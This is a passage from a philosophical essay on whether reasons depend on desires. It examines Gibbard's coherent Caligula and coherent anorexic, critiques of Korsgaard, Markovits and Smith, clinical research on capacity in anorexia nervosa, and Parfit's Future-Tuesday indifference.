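The result depends on what Caligula wants. If he wants to inflict the suffering himself, his principle may defeat its own purpose, because a world of Caligulas could leave him chained to a wall, unable to hurt anyone. An ordinary cruel person hates being hurt, so he cannot easily want everyone to act as he does. The test rules out both of these desires but not the purest form of cruelty, which is a desire for suffering no matter who inflicts it. R. M. Hare met the same difficulty in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), where he also required people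 to accept their principles from the victim's position. He conceded that this requirement would not move a fanatical Nazi who sincerely wanted to be killed himself if he turned out to be Jewish.

### Whether reasons are public

The fifth step, from valuing my own humanity to valuing everyone's, faces an objection that Korsgaard raises herself, because critics had already used it against similar arguments by Thomas Nagel and Alan Gewirth. Consistency can force Caligula to admit that his victims' humanity matters to them, as his own matters to him, and that their desires give them reasons, but it cannot make him care about their humanity or treat their reasons as his.

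Korsgaard accepts this. She adds that even a successful argument from consistency would show only that Caligula owes it to himself to treat his victims decently, while she wants to show that he owes it to them. So she attacks the objection's assumption that each person's reasons belong to that person alone.

Korsgaard takes her model from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined someone inventing a word, "S", for a sensation that nobody else could ever understand. The inventor's only test for whether he is having S is that he feels like saying "S". He can therefore never use the word wrongly, and Wittgenstein concluded that it has no meaning. She argues that reasons work in the same way. To say that something is a reason to act is to say that someone should act because of it, which requires someone to make the demand and someone who might fail to meet it. Within one person, the thinking self makes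 the demand and the acting self obeys or disobeys. But if these demands are not essentially private, she thinks, other people can make them on us too.

Korsgaard tries to show that they constantly do. Anyone who understands English and hears "picture a yellow spot" will find it hard not to picture one. A man whose friend calls his name in the street can walk on, but he will now be ignoring her, and he will probably feel that he owes her an excuse. When a student asks to see a busy teacher, they look for a time that suits both. She thinks it more natural to describe them as reasoning together than as two people who consult their own interests in private and then announce the results.

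Korsgaard's most relevant example is of one stranger tormenting another. The victim says, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realizes that he would not merely dislike it but resent it, and that resenting it means thinking the other person is obliged to stop. If he thinks his own objection would oblige others merely because he is a person, he has to accept that another person's objection obliges him. He could escape this conclusion only by replying that he is special. Korsgaard thinks this never really happens, because anyone who hears the victim's words as words and not as noise already recognizes that both of them are someone.

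Caligula understands his victim's pleas. He knows that the victim has a reason to want the pain to stop, and he needs to know this to torture effectively. But he can know it without acquiring a reason to stop. Similarly, two bidders at an auction can explain to each other why they want the painting, and understand each other's reasons, without either acquiring a reason to let the other have it.

The comparison with language also proves less than Korsgaard needs. She notes that Wittgenstein's argument rules out a language that nobody else could learn, but not one that only one person happens to use. The parallel conclusion is that nobody can have a reason that others could not in principle understand. Caligula's reasons pass this test, since anyone can understand his policy and could even adopt it. Sobel, replying to Markovits rather than Korsgaard, distinguishes two claims. The first is that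 if a person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances, anyone relevantly like her in those circumstances has such a reason too. The second is that if her values give her reasons, they give reasons to everybody. The argument about language supports something like the first claim, but Caligula would have to accept the second before his victims' pleas gave him a reason to stop.

The victim's question, "How would you like it?", need not trap him either. A coherent Caligula under torture might scream and struggle without resenting his torturer. If the torturer is another Caligula, he can admit that the man has reason to torture him. Korsgaard's argument probably still applies to nearly everyone else. People find it hard to ignore one another, and most tormentors would resent being tormented, so the victim's question exposes an inconsistency in them. Korsgaard's own critic, the egoist,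 objects that this is only a fact about human psychology, and she has not shown that it holds for every possible agent.

She also cannot appeal to the awfulness of pain, as many of her opponents would, because she holds that pain is the perception of a reason to change one's condition, rather than a reason itself. Caligula can accept this account of his victims' pain and again see their reasons accurately, while regarding those reasons as theirs and not his.

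### Markovits on why our ends matter

Markovits, who accused the single-minded stamp collector of lacking humility, starts from a power she thinks every agent has, rather than relying on how people address one another. Whatever an agent still values after deliberating properly gives her a reason. According to Sobel, Markovits then argues that the agent must explain why she has this power, and that the explanation cannot be one on which her values give reasons only to her. The only coherent explanation, on this argument, is that what the agent values matters because she matters. Since other people matter in the same way, what they rationally value gives her reasons too.

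An agent might refuse to explain why her rational values give her reasons. She might just list cases, saying that if she rationally values eating pomegranates, she has a reason to eat them, that if she rationally values playing Parcheesi, she has a reason to play it, and so on. Markovits calls this arbitrary and dogmatic. But Caligula can borrow the principle of Sobel's modest stamp collector, that each person's rational values give that person reasons. This principle explains both his reason to torture and his victims' reason to run.

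Markovits raises several objections to this principle, but Sobel thinks a subjectivist can accept most of what the objections demand. Markovits says that a person who pursues her ends takes them to be justified in a way that others should be able to recognize. Subjectivists agree, which is why they publish papers defending their view. Markovits also quotes the Kantian Onora O'Neill, who says that anyone offering others a principle as a reason must offer one they could adopt and use to organize their actions. But anybody could adopt the principle that each person's rational values give that person reasons.

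The objection that would make a difference starts from Markovits's suspicion that she can recognize a parent's special reason to benefit his own child only if she also sees some value, from everyone's point of view, in people benefiting their own children. If all reasons were like this, Caligula could not recognize his own reason to pursue his ends without seeing value in other people's pursuit of theirs. Sobel replies that Markovits gives no argument for this suspicion, so she has not shown that someone who rejects it is inconsistent. Her claim is also about what people can recognize, so even if it were true, it might be a fact about human psychology and not about reasons.

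Other cases count against the suspicion. Most people can see that a burglar has a reason to wear gloves without finding any value in undetected burglary. Markovits could reply that the burglar has no genuine reason to wear them, because a proper deliberator would not want to burgle houses. But this reply assumes that every proper deliberator would give up such ends, which is what she is trying to prove.

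When Caligula explained why his policy matters, he refused to add Markovits's remaining thought. She finds it mysterious that satisfying our desires should matter if neither we, the things we want, nor getting them has value in itself. Her solution is that things matter "because they matter to us, and we matter". Sobel denies that subjectivists think people have no value. On their view, someone who cares about nothing still differs from a rock, because she would have reasons as soon as she began to care about something, and this may be all that mattering amounts to. He adds that if Markovits requires people to matter from everyone's point of view, she has assumed her conclusion. He also doubts the general principle behind her reasoning, that a whole cannot have a property that all its parts lack.

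Markovits's starting point is open to question too. She defends the power by what Sobel calls reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. This may persuade readers who share her initial judgments, but an agent who does not share them can reject the starting point without contradicting himself. Sobel reports that Markovits now accepts this but thinks the later part of her argument can do without the starting point, and he is not convinced. Her argument may still explain well, to a reader who believes that people matter, why their ends matter. But Caligula does not begin with that belief, and the argument does not show that he is inconsistent for lacking it.

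### Smith on what it is to be an ideal agent

Smith's recent work is constitutivist. Constitutivists about morality, as *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) uses the term, think we can learn what moral reasons there are from what it is to be an agent. *A Constitutivist Theory of Reasons* (2013) relies on Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that, for some kinds of thing, if we know what the thing is, we know what a good one would be. For example, anyone who knows what a toaster is can tell a good one from one that burns the bread. Smith holds that an agent is something that can find out about the world and act to realize its desires in it, so an ideal agent does both as well as possible.

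These two abilities can conflict. Suppose a man's strongest desire is to believe that he is a great singer, whatever the evidence. He can satisfy it only by ruining his ability to find out the truth. Smith argues that an ideal agent must be immune to such conflicts, which requires a very strong desire not to interfere with her own use of her abilities. She also depends on having those abilities at other times, since today's reasoning relies on yesterday's memories and tomorrow's actions carry out today's plans. So she must want to help ensure that she has them. Smith then argues that limiting these desires to herself would be arbitrary. He concludes that an ideal agent wants to help everyone to have the abilities of an agent and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. If a person's reasons depend on what his ideal counterpart would want, then even Caligula has a reason to help people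 and not to interfere with them.

It seems hard to show that Caligula is incoherent in this way. Unlike the would-be singer's desire, which is about his own beliefs, Caligula's is about other people's pain, so he needs accurate beliefs to satisfy it and has no motive to deceive himself. Smith can answer that an ideal agent would be safe from such conflicts whatever else she came to want, and not just because her present desires happen to avoid them. But she could be safe in more than one way. For instance, she might have a settled desire to be rid of any wish that required her to deceive herself, and otherwise care only about her other ends.

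The larger gap is between oneself and others. Caligula depends on his own later abilities because his later self will carry out his plans. He wants other people to be competent only as a means, and only if they are useful to him, as doctors and informants are. Sobel argues, against Markovits, that it is not arbitrary to tie a person's reasons more closely to her own future concerns than to a stranger's, since she exists over time and will have those concerns herself. If Sobel is right, Smith cannot simply call it arbitrary to stop at oneself. Like Korsgaard, he needs a further reason for the step from one's own agency to everyone's.

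Even if we grant Smith the step, it is unclear how much of Caligula's behaviour it forbids. A requirement not to interfere with rational agency plainly covers the rack, because a person on the rack cannot think or act. It less clearly covers a steady ache that leaves its victim able to plan and work, and it may not protect creatures that suffer but are not rational agents. Caligula might comply by leaving people alone and torturing mice instead. Smith's argument does establish that anyone who wants to achieve anything has a strong interest in keeping his own mind in working order, but a torturer can accept that and still torture others.

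### Shmagency

David Enoch raised a different kind of objection to constitutivism in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard or Smith shows that nobody who lacks a certain aim counts as an agent. Caligula lacks the aim, so he is not an agent and what he does is not action. Enoch thinks that someone in this position can be content to be a shmagent, who is very like an agent but lacks the aim, and to perform shmactions, which are very like actions. Such a person can still ask why he should be an agent instead. To answer, the constitutivist would need a reason that does not come from the nature of agency, and the theory was supposed to do without such reasons.

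Even if Caligula did not count as an agent, he could still gather information, weigh the risks of a plan, take advice and regret his mistakes. Telling him that these activities do not strictly amount to agency would not expose any conflict among his attitudes or give him anything to change his mind about.

Constitutivists reply that agency is not optional in the way the objection assumes, because a shmagent who asks why he should be an agent is already one. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), Luca Ferrero contrasts agency with games such as chess. A person can step back from chess and ask whether it is worth playing, and she can answer by appealing to the rest of her life. But anyone who asks whether agency is worth having is already exercising it by weighing reasons. David Velleman likewise argued in *How We Get Along* (2009) that there is no position outside agency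 from which to demand a reason for it.

Enoch answered in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011) that being unable to escape something does not give it authority. A person who could not stop playing chess or trying to checkmate her opponent might still wonder whether she had any reason to win. Agents can ask the same about the aims that come with being agents. A constitutivist who says that such an aim justifies itself needs an argument other than the fact that nobody can get rid of it.

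Ferrero's reply is strongest when "agent" is defined minimally. It is hard to imagine someone who asks for reasons but has no ends, never takes the means to any end, and doesn't care whether his beliefs are true. But Caligula has ends, takes the means to them and wants true beliefs, so he is already an agent in this sense and violates none of the requirements of agency. If an agent must also value humanity, or want to help others and not interfere with them, then Caligula is not an agent, but agency in that sense is escapable, because he can ask Enoch's question, understand the answers and plan his day without it.

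## The ideally coherent anorexic

Gibbard's other famous example, from *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), his book on what it means to call something rational, is a woman who would rather starve to death than have a figure full enough to keep her alive. She harms only herself, so the question of what people owe one another does not arise. She knows what starving is doing to her, and she has pictured her death and the years she will lose as vividly as anyone can. Her attitudes are also consistent. She wants to be thin for its own sake, wants it more than she wants to live, and doesn't expect to have both.

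Most people who hear about her will probably call her choice irrational. Gibbard used the example to ask what they could mean.

### What the word "rational" means

Brandt suggests defining a rational choice as one the person would still make if she were fully informed and coherent. On that definition, it would be contradictory to say "Her choice is irrational, though she would still make it if she were fully informed and coherent," just as it is to say "He is a bachelor and has a wife." But the first statement doesn't seem contradictory. Someone who makes it may be wrong about her, but he has not misunderstood the word "irrational." Gibbard concluded that "rational" does not mean what a person would want if informed and coherent.

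The reasoning resembles an argument of Moore's that Gibbard calls "What's at issue?" and finds powerful. Suppose the woman has two sisters who agree about every fact, including what she would want under ideal conditions. One thinks the woman ought to eat, and the other thinks that starving makes sense for someone who values thinness so much. Their disagreement cannot be about what she would want under ideal conditions, because they agree about that.

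Gibbard answers that the sisters accept different norms, meaning rules that permit or forbid what people do, think and feel. His theory, norm-expressivism, in its simplest version holds that calling something rational expresses the speaker's acceptance of norms that permit it, which is different from reporting that acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* contrasts theories of this kind with the view that a speaker who calls an act right is saying that she approves of it. If the sisters were only reporting their approval, each would be describing her own mind, and both could be right.

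Gibbard later complicated the theory to deal with people who are unsure of the facts. As Sinnott-Armstrong (1993) explains in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, a judgment about rationality now rules out certain combinations of norms and facts. Suppose a friend doesn't know whether the woman understands the danger. He is sure that starving is irrational if she doesn't understand it, but undecided about whether it is irrational if she does. So he has ruled out every combination in which she doesn't understand the danger and the correct norms permit her to starve, and left the others open.

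Calling her irrational also involves more than rejecting her way of life for oneself. A man can live by a norm against drinking alcohol without thinking that people who drink are irrational. Gibbard calls this an existential commitment. The man also accepts higher-order norms, which are norms about what norms to accept, and these permit people to live by a different norm. The sister who thinks the woman irrational accepts a norm against starving for the sake of a figure, and a higher-order norm that requires everyone, including the woman, to accept it.

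Gibbard can therefore call the woman's choice irrational, as he can call Caligula's cruelty wrong, without finding any mistake of fact or logic in it. In his later lectures he compares ought-judgments to plans. On that account, thinking that she ought to eat is much like planning to eat if one were in her situation. Her situation includes her desires, so the plan has to cover the case of wanting thinness more than life.

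The woman can use the same theory to defend herself. She accepts norms that permit starving, may think that everyone ought to accept them, and can call her sister irrational for eating. The analysis of the word "irrational" does not settle which of them is right. This is not a defect in a theory of meaning, but it means that someone who wants to know whether the woman is irrational has to decide which norms to accept.

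Sinnott-Armstrong raises a problem about the higher-order norms. The critical sister might require everyone to reject starving for a figure, yet think a reasonable person could do without that requirement. In that case she does not really think the woman irrational, though by Gibbard's definition she does. Adding a norm that requires everyone to accept the requirement raises the same problem again, and so does every higher norm. Philosophers who believe there are facts about what is irrational avoid this regress, since such a fact would rule out contrary norms at every level.

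He also points out that a word can express an attitude and state a fact at the same time, and complains that Gibbard overlooked such mixed theories. The anorexic counts against one of them. If calling a choice irrational partly means that the person would not make it under ideal conditions, then calling hers irrational would still be contradictory. But her case does not count against a mixed theory on which the word partly means that the choice goes against the person's reasons. An objectivist could hold that theory and agree with everything Gibbard says about her coherence, so the example does not by itself favour expressivism.

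It also leaves subjectivists a reply, because a theory of what reasons depend on need not be a theory of what words mean. People who once denied that water is H2O were wrong, but they did not contradict themselves. A subjectivist can likewise say that people who call the woman irrational understand the word but are mistaken about her. Brandt offered his definition to replace a vague word, not to capture ordinary usage. To refute these philosophers, a critic has to show that the woman really has reason to eat, which the meaning of "rational" does not settle.

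### Beliefs, appreciation and values

Readers may find that conclusion easy to accept because they are thinking of real people with anorexia nervosa, who intensely fear gaining weight and see themselves as overweight whatever their size. The thinking of someone who refuses food because of this illness can go wrong in three ways, and an idealized version of that person would be free of only two of them.

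An anorexic may refuse food because she believes something false. In *The Thin End of the Wedge*, Tarasenko-Struc describes K, a 20-year-old student who rejected her diagnosis and insisted that her digestive system was failing, though specialists had found nothing wrong with it. K refused food and a feeding tube because she thought they would make her worse. If she learned the truth, she would lose her stated reason for refusing, as Williams's gin drinker would lose his wish to drink from the bottle if he learned what was in it.

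An anorexic may also know the facts but fail to appreciate them, meaning that she does not believe they apply to her. One patient told an interviewer that the illness could not kill her, because only very thin people died of it and she was fat. Full information would correct this too, as long as it included the truth about herself. If she assents to the truth but it makes no impression on her, a theorist can appeal to Railton's condition that the information be vivid. Actual patients often keep such beliefs whatever anyone tells them, but a philosopher who idealizes the patient stipulates that the false belief is gone.

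The remaining possibility is that her beliefs are accurate and her values are distorted. Tarasenko-Struc's second example, E, is 34 and has admired thinness since adolescence. It became the most important thing to her, and she gradually gave up tennis and travel and drifted away from her friends and family. When her doctor tells her that she will die within a year unless she has psychotherapy, she doesn't dispute the diagnosis or the danger, but says that she is willing to take the risk and cannot imagine life without her illness.

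Gibbard's description excludes every fault except this last one. The woman's full information rules out false beliefs and failures of appreciation, and her coherence rules out her sacrificing something she cares about more. She has no hope of surviving, though even E may. Anyone who thinks she has gone wrong has to hold that valuing thinness above life is a mistake, and a theory that idealizes only information and coherence gives no basis for that judgment.

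### What the clinical studies found

Doctors have a practical reason to separate these faults, because in many countries a patient with the capacity to make a treatment decision may refuse even life-saving treatment. The usual instrument for assessing capacity in psychiatry is a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. It measures whether a patient can express a choice, understand the relevant facts, appreciate that they apply to her and reason about the options, but it was not designed to assess her values.

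The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, with Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and other colleagues, used this tool alongside long interviews with patients. The philosopher Samuel Director collects their results in *Of Blood Transfusions and Feeding Tubes* (2021). The median score was 6 out of 6 for understanding, 4 out of 4 for appreciation and 6 out of 8 for reasoning. The patients knew so much about their illness that they found the checking patronizing. In one study, two of the ten participants did not fully appreciate that they had a disorder. One accepted the facts but was unsure that they amounted to an illness, and the other knew her weight but was convinced that she was too fat.

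In 2006 Tan's group suggested that the tool missed one reason some patients refuse treatment: "pathological values", which come from the disorder and are not properly the patient's own. The studies were well suited to finding out how patients think, but they had too few participants to show how common such values are.

A larger study by Isis Elzakkers and colleagues (2016) has been cited in a dispute about dying patients. In 2022 the physician Jennifer Gaudiani and two colleagues proposed a diagnosis of "terminal anorexia nervosa" for a small group of patients who had been ill for a long time and treated repeatedly. One criterion was that the patient have the capacity to decide to stop. Critics objected in *First, do no harm* (2022) that such patients can often list the risks and benefits of treatment but fail to appreciate how these apply to their own case, and that the proposal ignored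 what malnutrition does to the brain. Defenders cited Elzakkers in their reply, *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*. Her team assessed 70 adult women, who were on average 27.3 years old and had been ill for 8.6 years. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. On the MacArthur tool, 43 had full capacity and 25 had diminished capacity, which leaves two women unclassified.

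About a third of these women had impaired capacity. Tarasenko-Struc reports that poor appreciation was especially noticeable among them, and that the more underweight women tended to be worse at making decisions. Sherri Turrell and colleagues (2010) found a different weakness in 35 adolescents with the illness, who reasoned less well than a comparison group.

The third who did poorly matter less to the philosophical argument than to a hospital. If a woman's refusal depends on not believing that she is in danger, a theory based on what she would want with full information does not imply that she has a reason to starve. Any counterexamples to the theory would be among the other two thirds, but passing the test does not make a woman one of Gibbard's ideally coherent anorexics. Some who passed may have accepted treatment, and others may have had conflicting desires that the test does not measure.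 Tarasenko-Struc notes that nobody seems to know how many patients embrace their illness as fully as E does.

Many doctors doubt that anorexic patients' refusals of treatment reflect their own wishes. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* reports that 72 per cent of survey respondents agreed that refusing treatment is due to the illness and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality. Forty per cent thought that patients with mild anorexia could reason properly about treatment, but only 8 per cent thought that patients with severe anorexia could. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) presented a case to 53 physicians in Japan, 85 in Britain and 85 in the United States. Of these, 23, 32 and 35 per cent respectively believed that such patients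 lack capacity. Those who believed this gave significantly more weight to disordered values than the others did.

The psychiatrists' low opinion of severely ill patients' reasoning is hard to reconcile with the scores Tan's group recorded. The doctors may notice something in practice that a structured interview misses, or they may be inferring incapacity from the diagnosis. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* (2023) reports the complaint that many assessments are circular in this way, and that assessors disregard the patient's reasoning.

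In June 2025 the House of Commons amended an assisted dying bill for England and Wales so that nobody would count as terminally ill merely because they had voluntarily stopped eating or drinking. The clinicians' disagreement affects whom this amendment would cover, since many psychiatrists would deny that a severely ill patient's refusal to eat is voluntary.

### Whether real patients are like her

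A patient who passes every test may still differ from Gibbard's woman in what she wants. Director quotes Tan's finding that patients seldom expressed an active wish to die and did not see losing weight as a way of dying, though life mattered less to them than it might have. According to *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, some patients are clear that they want to live but do not see death as imminent. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, an ethical framework from 2017, mentions both people for whom thinness has become more important than life and people who wish to recover but cannot bring themselves to choose recovery. The wishes of this second group conflict with their choices, so they are not coherent eccentrics.

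Many patients also change their minds. Tarasenko-Struc cites the American Psychiatric Association's figure that a majority recover within five years, and an interview study by Tan, Hope and Stewart (2003) in which former patients were grateful for life-saving treatment that doctors had forced on them, even though it was distressing. *Anorexia Nervosa and the Language of Authenticity* (Hope, Tan and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with 29 young women, many of whom distinguished a real self from the anorexia and spoke of the illness as something that had taken over.

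These reports are not conclusive. A woman who has recovered judges her earlier refusal by her current values, and while she was ill she might have predicted the change in her values and dreaded it. Her gratitude shows that her values changed, but we need a further argument to show that the later ones are more truly hers. Researchers also cannot interview anyone who died. Still, if hunger itself sustains the desire, we can reasonably doubt that the desire reveals much about what she cares about.

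A subjectivist could account for this doubt by requiring that the idealized person be adequately nourished as well as informed. This condition has some justification, because starvation impairs concentration and clear thinking, and the theory already requires her to think clearly. If a person's fixation on thinness would fade as she recovered, the theory would then imply that she has reason to eat.

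Even after being well fed for a year, Gibbard's woman could think as clearly as anyone and still want her starving self to go on starving. The clinical evidence gives subjectivists some reason to expect that few actual people, and perhaps none, would keep this desire under ideal conditions. But that supports only the weak form of convergence, and Gibbard's woman is still a counterexample to the strong form.

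### Can a value disqualify a refusal?

Real patients who resemble E present doctors with a similar problem. Gadsby (2025), in *Pathologizing Values*, points out that valuing thinness harms people in two ways: it makes them lose weight, and it leads them to refuse treatment, because any treatment involves gaining weight. Doctors often feed dangerously malnourished patients against their will. But most people think an adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds. If both patients understand what they are refusing, it is hard to say why doctors may override only one of them.

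Director argues that they may not. He assumes that a refusal is valid if it is informed, competent and voluntary, and that anyone who wants to override it has to show that it fails one of these conditions. He then argues that each possible reason for treating the two patients differently either applies to the Witness as well or is a bad reason.

A critic may say that the patient with anorexia acts on a false belief. But many people think the Witness does too, and false beliefs do not generally invalidate decisions. A man who buys a used car because he expects it to run for another 100,000 miles cannot demand his money back when it lasts half as long. Doctors may not force chemotherapy on a patient who refuses it because of a demonstrably false belief that it will drive her insane.

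Another critic may say that a disorder causes the refusal. Director replies with the case of a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who is terrified of dirty dish towels. Exposure to the things she fears is the standard treatment, but it would still be wrong for her partner to touch her with one after she has refused. Director adds that a belief's origin in an illness could matter only if it made the belief involuntary, and he thinks religious beliefs are no more voluntary than beliefs caused by illness.

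Only the argument about values bears on Gibbard's woman. Director agrees that ranking thinness above life is irrational, but he doubts that it is irrational enough to make a person incompetent, since the Witness ranks religious integrity above life. A critic can answer that the Witness's ranking makes sense if he believes a transfusion will send him to hell. Director replies that if the ranking is rational because it is internally consistent, a patient can also consistently believe that life without being thin is worse than death.

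He concedes that some patients are incompetent, including the woman who thought she was too fat to die. He deals with the differences between the patient and a Witness mostly one at a time, and a critic can say that they matter in combination. The patient's value comes from an illness, the illness impairs her thinking, treatment often removes the value, and afterwards she is often glad. Few people would say all of that about a Witness. But later gladness alone is a dangerous ground for coercion, since it would allow parents to abduct an adult convert from a strict sect if they were confident that he would eventually thank them.

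Other philosophers and psychiatrists have tried to add a condition to the standard test of capacity, and Tarasenko-Struc finds fault with each proposal. Following Tan, Scott Kim requires that the patient be able to decide by her own authentic values rather than values a disorder has imposed on her. But a disorder can give someone a harmless attachment to cleanliness, while E's admiration for thinness is older than her illness and may be as much her own as any of her other values. Louis Charland and colleagues propose that anorexia is a passion, an obsessive state that takes over a person's thinking. But ambition and romantic love can do the same, and Tarasenko-Struc thinks doctors would have to respect the refusal of a football fanatic who would rather die than lose a foot.

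Jennifer Hawkins proposes a test based on the patient's own good. Under it, a patient who passes the standard test still lacks capacity if there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake, judged by what she cares about or will come to care about, and if she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. This covers many real patients, and counting what they will come to care about lets it cover some whose present values are consistent. Tarasenko-Struc objects that it may cover too many people, such as a smoker with nicotine dependence who refuses help to stop. Hawkins's test could not cover Gibbard's woman, who will never come to care more about living than about being thin. Tarasenko-Struc concludes that nobody has yet satisfactorily justified force-feeding patients who have capacity, though he leaves open that doctors may need a new account of capacity or a weaker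 principle against paternalism.

The Witness also raises an awkward question for theories that idealize information. If no God forbids transfusions, a fully informed Witness would know this and would presumably want the blood, whereas Gibbard's woman would still refuse food. Such a theory then implies that he has reason to accept treatment and she has reason to refuse it, yet most people think doctors should respect his refusal and override hers. A subjectivist can explain part of this by saying that the right to refuse treatment does not depend on having good reasons to refuse it. Director also separates the right from the reasons, defending the anorexic patient's right to refuse while thinking her irrational.

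## Future-Tuesday indifference

Gibbard's anorexic gives up her life for something most people think worthless, but Derek Parfit's best-known eccentric has no unusual ambition. He likes pleasure and dislikes pain, as nearly everyone does. His only oddity is that he doesn't care about any pleasure or pain he will feel on a future Tuesday.

Parfit introduced the man with Future-Tuesday Indifference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He is a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about possible pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. Throughout every Tuesday, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday, and he would always choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest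 pain on any other day.

Parfit gave the man no belief that might help to justify his indifference, which Parfit called "a bare fact". The man knows that the operation will hurt much more on Tuesday, and that the person who suffers then will be just as much himself. He has no strange theory of time, and he knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar, with an arbitrary name that comes from a false religion.

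### Why Parfit chose Tuesdays

To answer Hume's followers, Parfit needed an example of a desire that was irrational in itself, and such examples are hard to find. People at the edge of a cliff sometimes feel an urge to jump, but for some of them it is an urge to soar through the air, and envying birds is not irrational. Lovers who jump to their deaths at the height of ecstasy may want to avoid its decline. Nagel imagined someone who wanted parsley on the moon, and Parfit thought this an excellent whim.

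Parfit could not use ordinary likes and dislikes either. He loved cold showers, which other people hate, and he held that neither attitude can be irrational. So he turned to preferences between experiences, where a person finds one experience more painful than another and has to choose. Someone may choose the worse pain for a purpose, such as doing penance, toughening himself, training his will or hoping that suffering will make him wise. The Tuesday man has no such purpose. He prefers the agony only because it will come on a Tuesday, and Parfit said that this is no reason.

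Parfit described two other imaginary people alongside the Tuesday man. One cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. He would rather have three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time than two weeks in eleven, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. The other gives generously to victims of fires and floods who live less than a mile from his home, but won't help those who live a mile and a quarter away. Each person's concern changes at an arbitrary line, though the suffering is the same on both sides. In an interview, Parfit (1995) called the Tuesday man's indifference a "purely imaginary attitude to time" and compared it with the common habit of caring more about the near future, which may or may not be irrational too.

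In 1984 Parfit drew a fairly modest conclusion from the case. He used "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree, and he did not claim that reasons never depend on desires. He defended the Critical Present-aim Theory, on which a person has most reason to do what would best fulfil those of her present desires that are not irrational. The theory excludes future-Tuesday indifference as an irrational desire.

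A subjectivist will reply that the day does give the man a reason if he cares about which day his pains fall on, just as Sobel's liking for chocolate ice cream gives Sobel one. But liking chocolate changes what it is like to eat it, whereas the man's indifference on Monday does not make Tuesday's operation hurt less. Parfit's objection therefore depends on agony being just as bad for this man on a Tuesday as on any other day.

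### The man who changes at midnight

Parfit's man is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays, so an account of him must also cover what happens when a Tuesday arrives. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Richard Chappell's reply to Street, reports that she distinguished two ways of understanding him. He may be a man whose preferences change at midnight, so that he wakes on Tuesday horrified by what he has scheduled for that day. We can call him the changeable man.

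Suppose a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is booked for an operation on Wednesday that will cause him 1 unit of pain. Having it on Tuesday would cause him 100 units. Losing £100 is as bad for him as 1 unit of pain, because he would have to go without some pleasure at the weekend. On Monday the clinic offers to move the operation to Tuesday for £10. He gives Tuesday's pain no weight, so he compares avoiding 1 unit of pain with a loss as bad as a tenth of a unit, and he pays.

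On Tuesday morning, a few hours before the operation, he cares about the 100 units as anyone would. The clinic offers to move the operation back to Wednesday for £1,000. The £1,000 is worth 10 units to him, and the move spares him 99, so he pays again. He now has his original booking and £1,010 less. On both Monday and Tuesday, he would rather have that booking with the money than without it.

He can protect himself by looking ahead, as Francene could, and turning down Monday's offer. Or he can pay the clinic on Monday to refuse all further requests. He will pay anything under £100 for this arrangement, because on Monday escaping Wednesday's single unit of pain is worth up to that much to him. By Tuesday morning he would pay up to £9,900 to get out of it. The clinic can no longer exploit him, but he spends Tuesday in an agony he arranged himself and is desperate to escape. Chappell reports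 Street's point that the man's earlier and later stages are effectively at war. Chappell adds that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday, which raises the moral question of whether the man may impose such suffering on someone who does not consent to it.

Parfit's man who cares half as much about anything more than twelve months away has the same trouble, so it has little to do with Tuesdays. Today he will pay to exchange two weeks of pain in eleven months' time for three weeks of pain in thirteen. Two months from now, both dates will fall within the year, so he will count the three weeks in full and pay to change back.

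Ordinary people reverse their preferences too, as Parfit (1984) observed in *Rationality and Time*. Five minutes before taking a plaster off his leg, he decides to wrench it off in one moment of agony, but when the time comes he eases it off hair by hair. Hume noticed that he always resolved to prefer the greater good when a choice was a year away, but that as it came closer a new inclination to the present good made his resolution hard to keep. Parfit's explanation is that we discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, so we can come to prefer a small, nearby reward to a larger, later one that we preferred from further away. The Tuesday man's preferences reverse in the opposite direction, since he is reckless about a Tuesday that is still ahead and becomes sensible when it arrives.

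The changeable man's preferences conflict, then, but that conflict does not determine which one he should give up. He could start caring about Tuesdays on Monday, or he could stop caring about them on Tuesday. A subjectivist might say that he already has a reason on Monday to avoid the agony, because on Tuesday he will want so badly to avoid it. Other subjectivists think that only a person's present concerns give her reasons now. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2019) discusses how subjectivists should treat the reasons a person will have later. If future concerns do count, subjectivists can criticize the changeable man without judging the content of his desires, but only because he will come to care about the agony on Tuesday.

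### The man who never minds Tuesdays

Street's other way of understanding the case is that the man's preferences stay the same all week, Tuesdays included. This constant man does not care on Monday about Tuesday's pain, does not care about it while the surgeon is cutting, and does not regret it on Wednesday. We can write his view of any plan as a weighted sum. Take the pain that the plan would cause on each day, multiply it by that day's weight, and add the results:

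Badness = (weight of Monday × Monday's pain) + (weight of Tuesday × Tuesday's pain) + … + (weight of Sunday × Sunday's pain)

Tuesday's weight is 0 and every other day's weight is 1. The changeable man uses the same formula on Monday, but when Tuesday comes he raises that Tuesday's weight to 1. The two of them therefore judge the operations like this:

| Who is choosing, and when | Operation on Tuesday (100 units) | Operation on Wednesday (1 unit) | Choice |
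|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable man on Monday | 0 × 100 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Tuesday |
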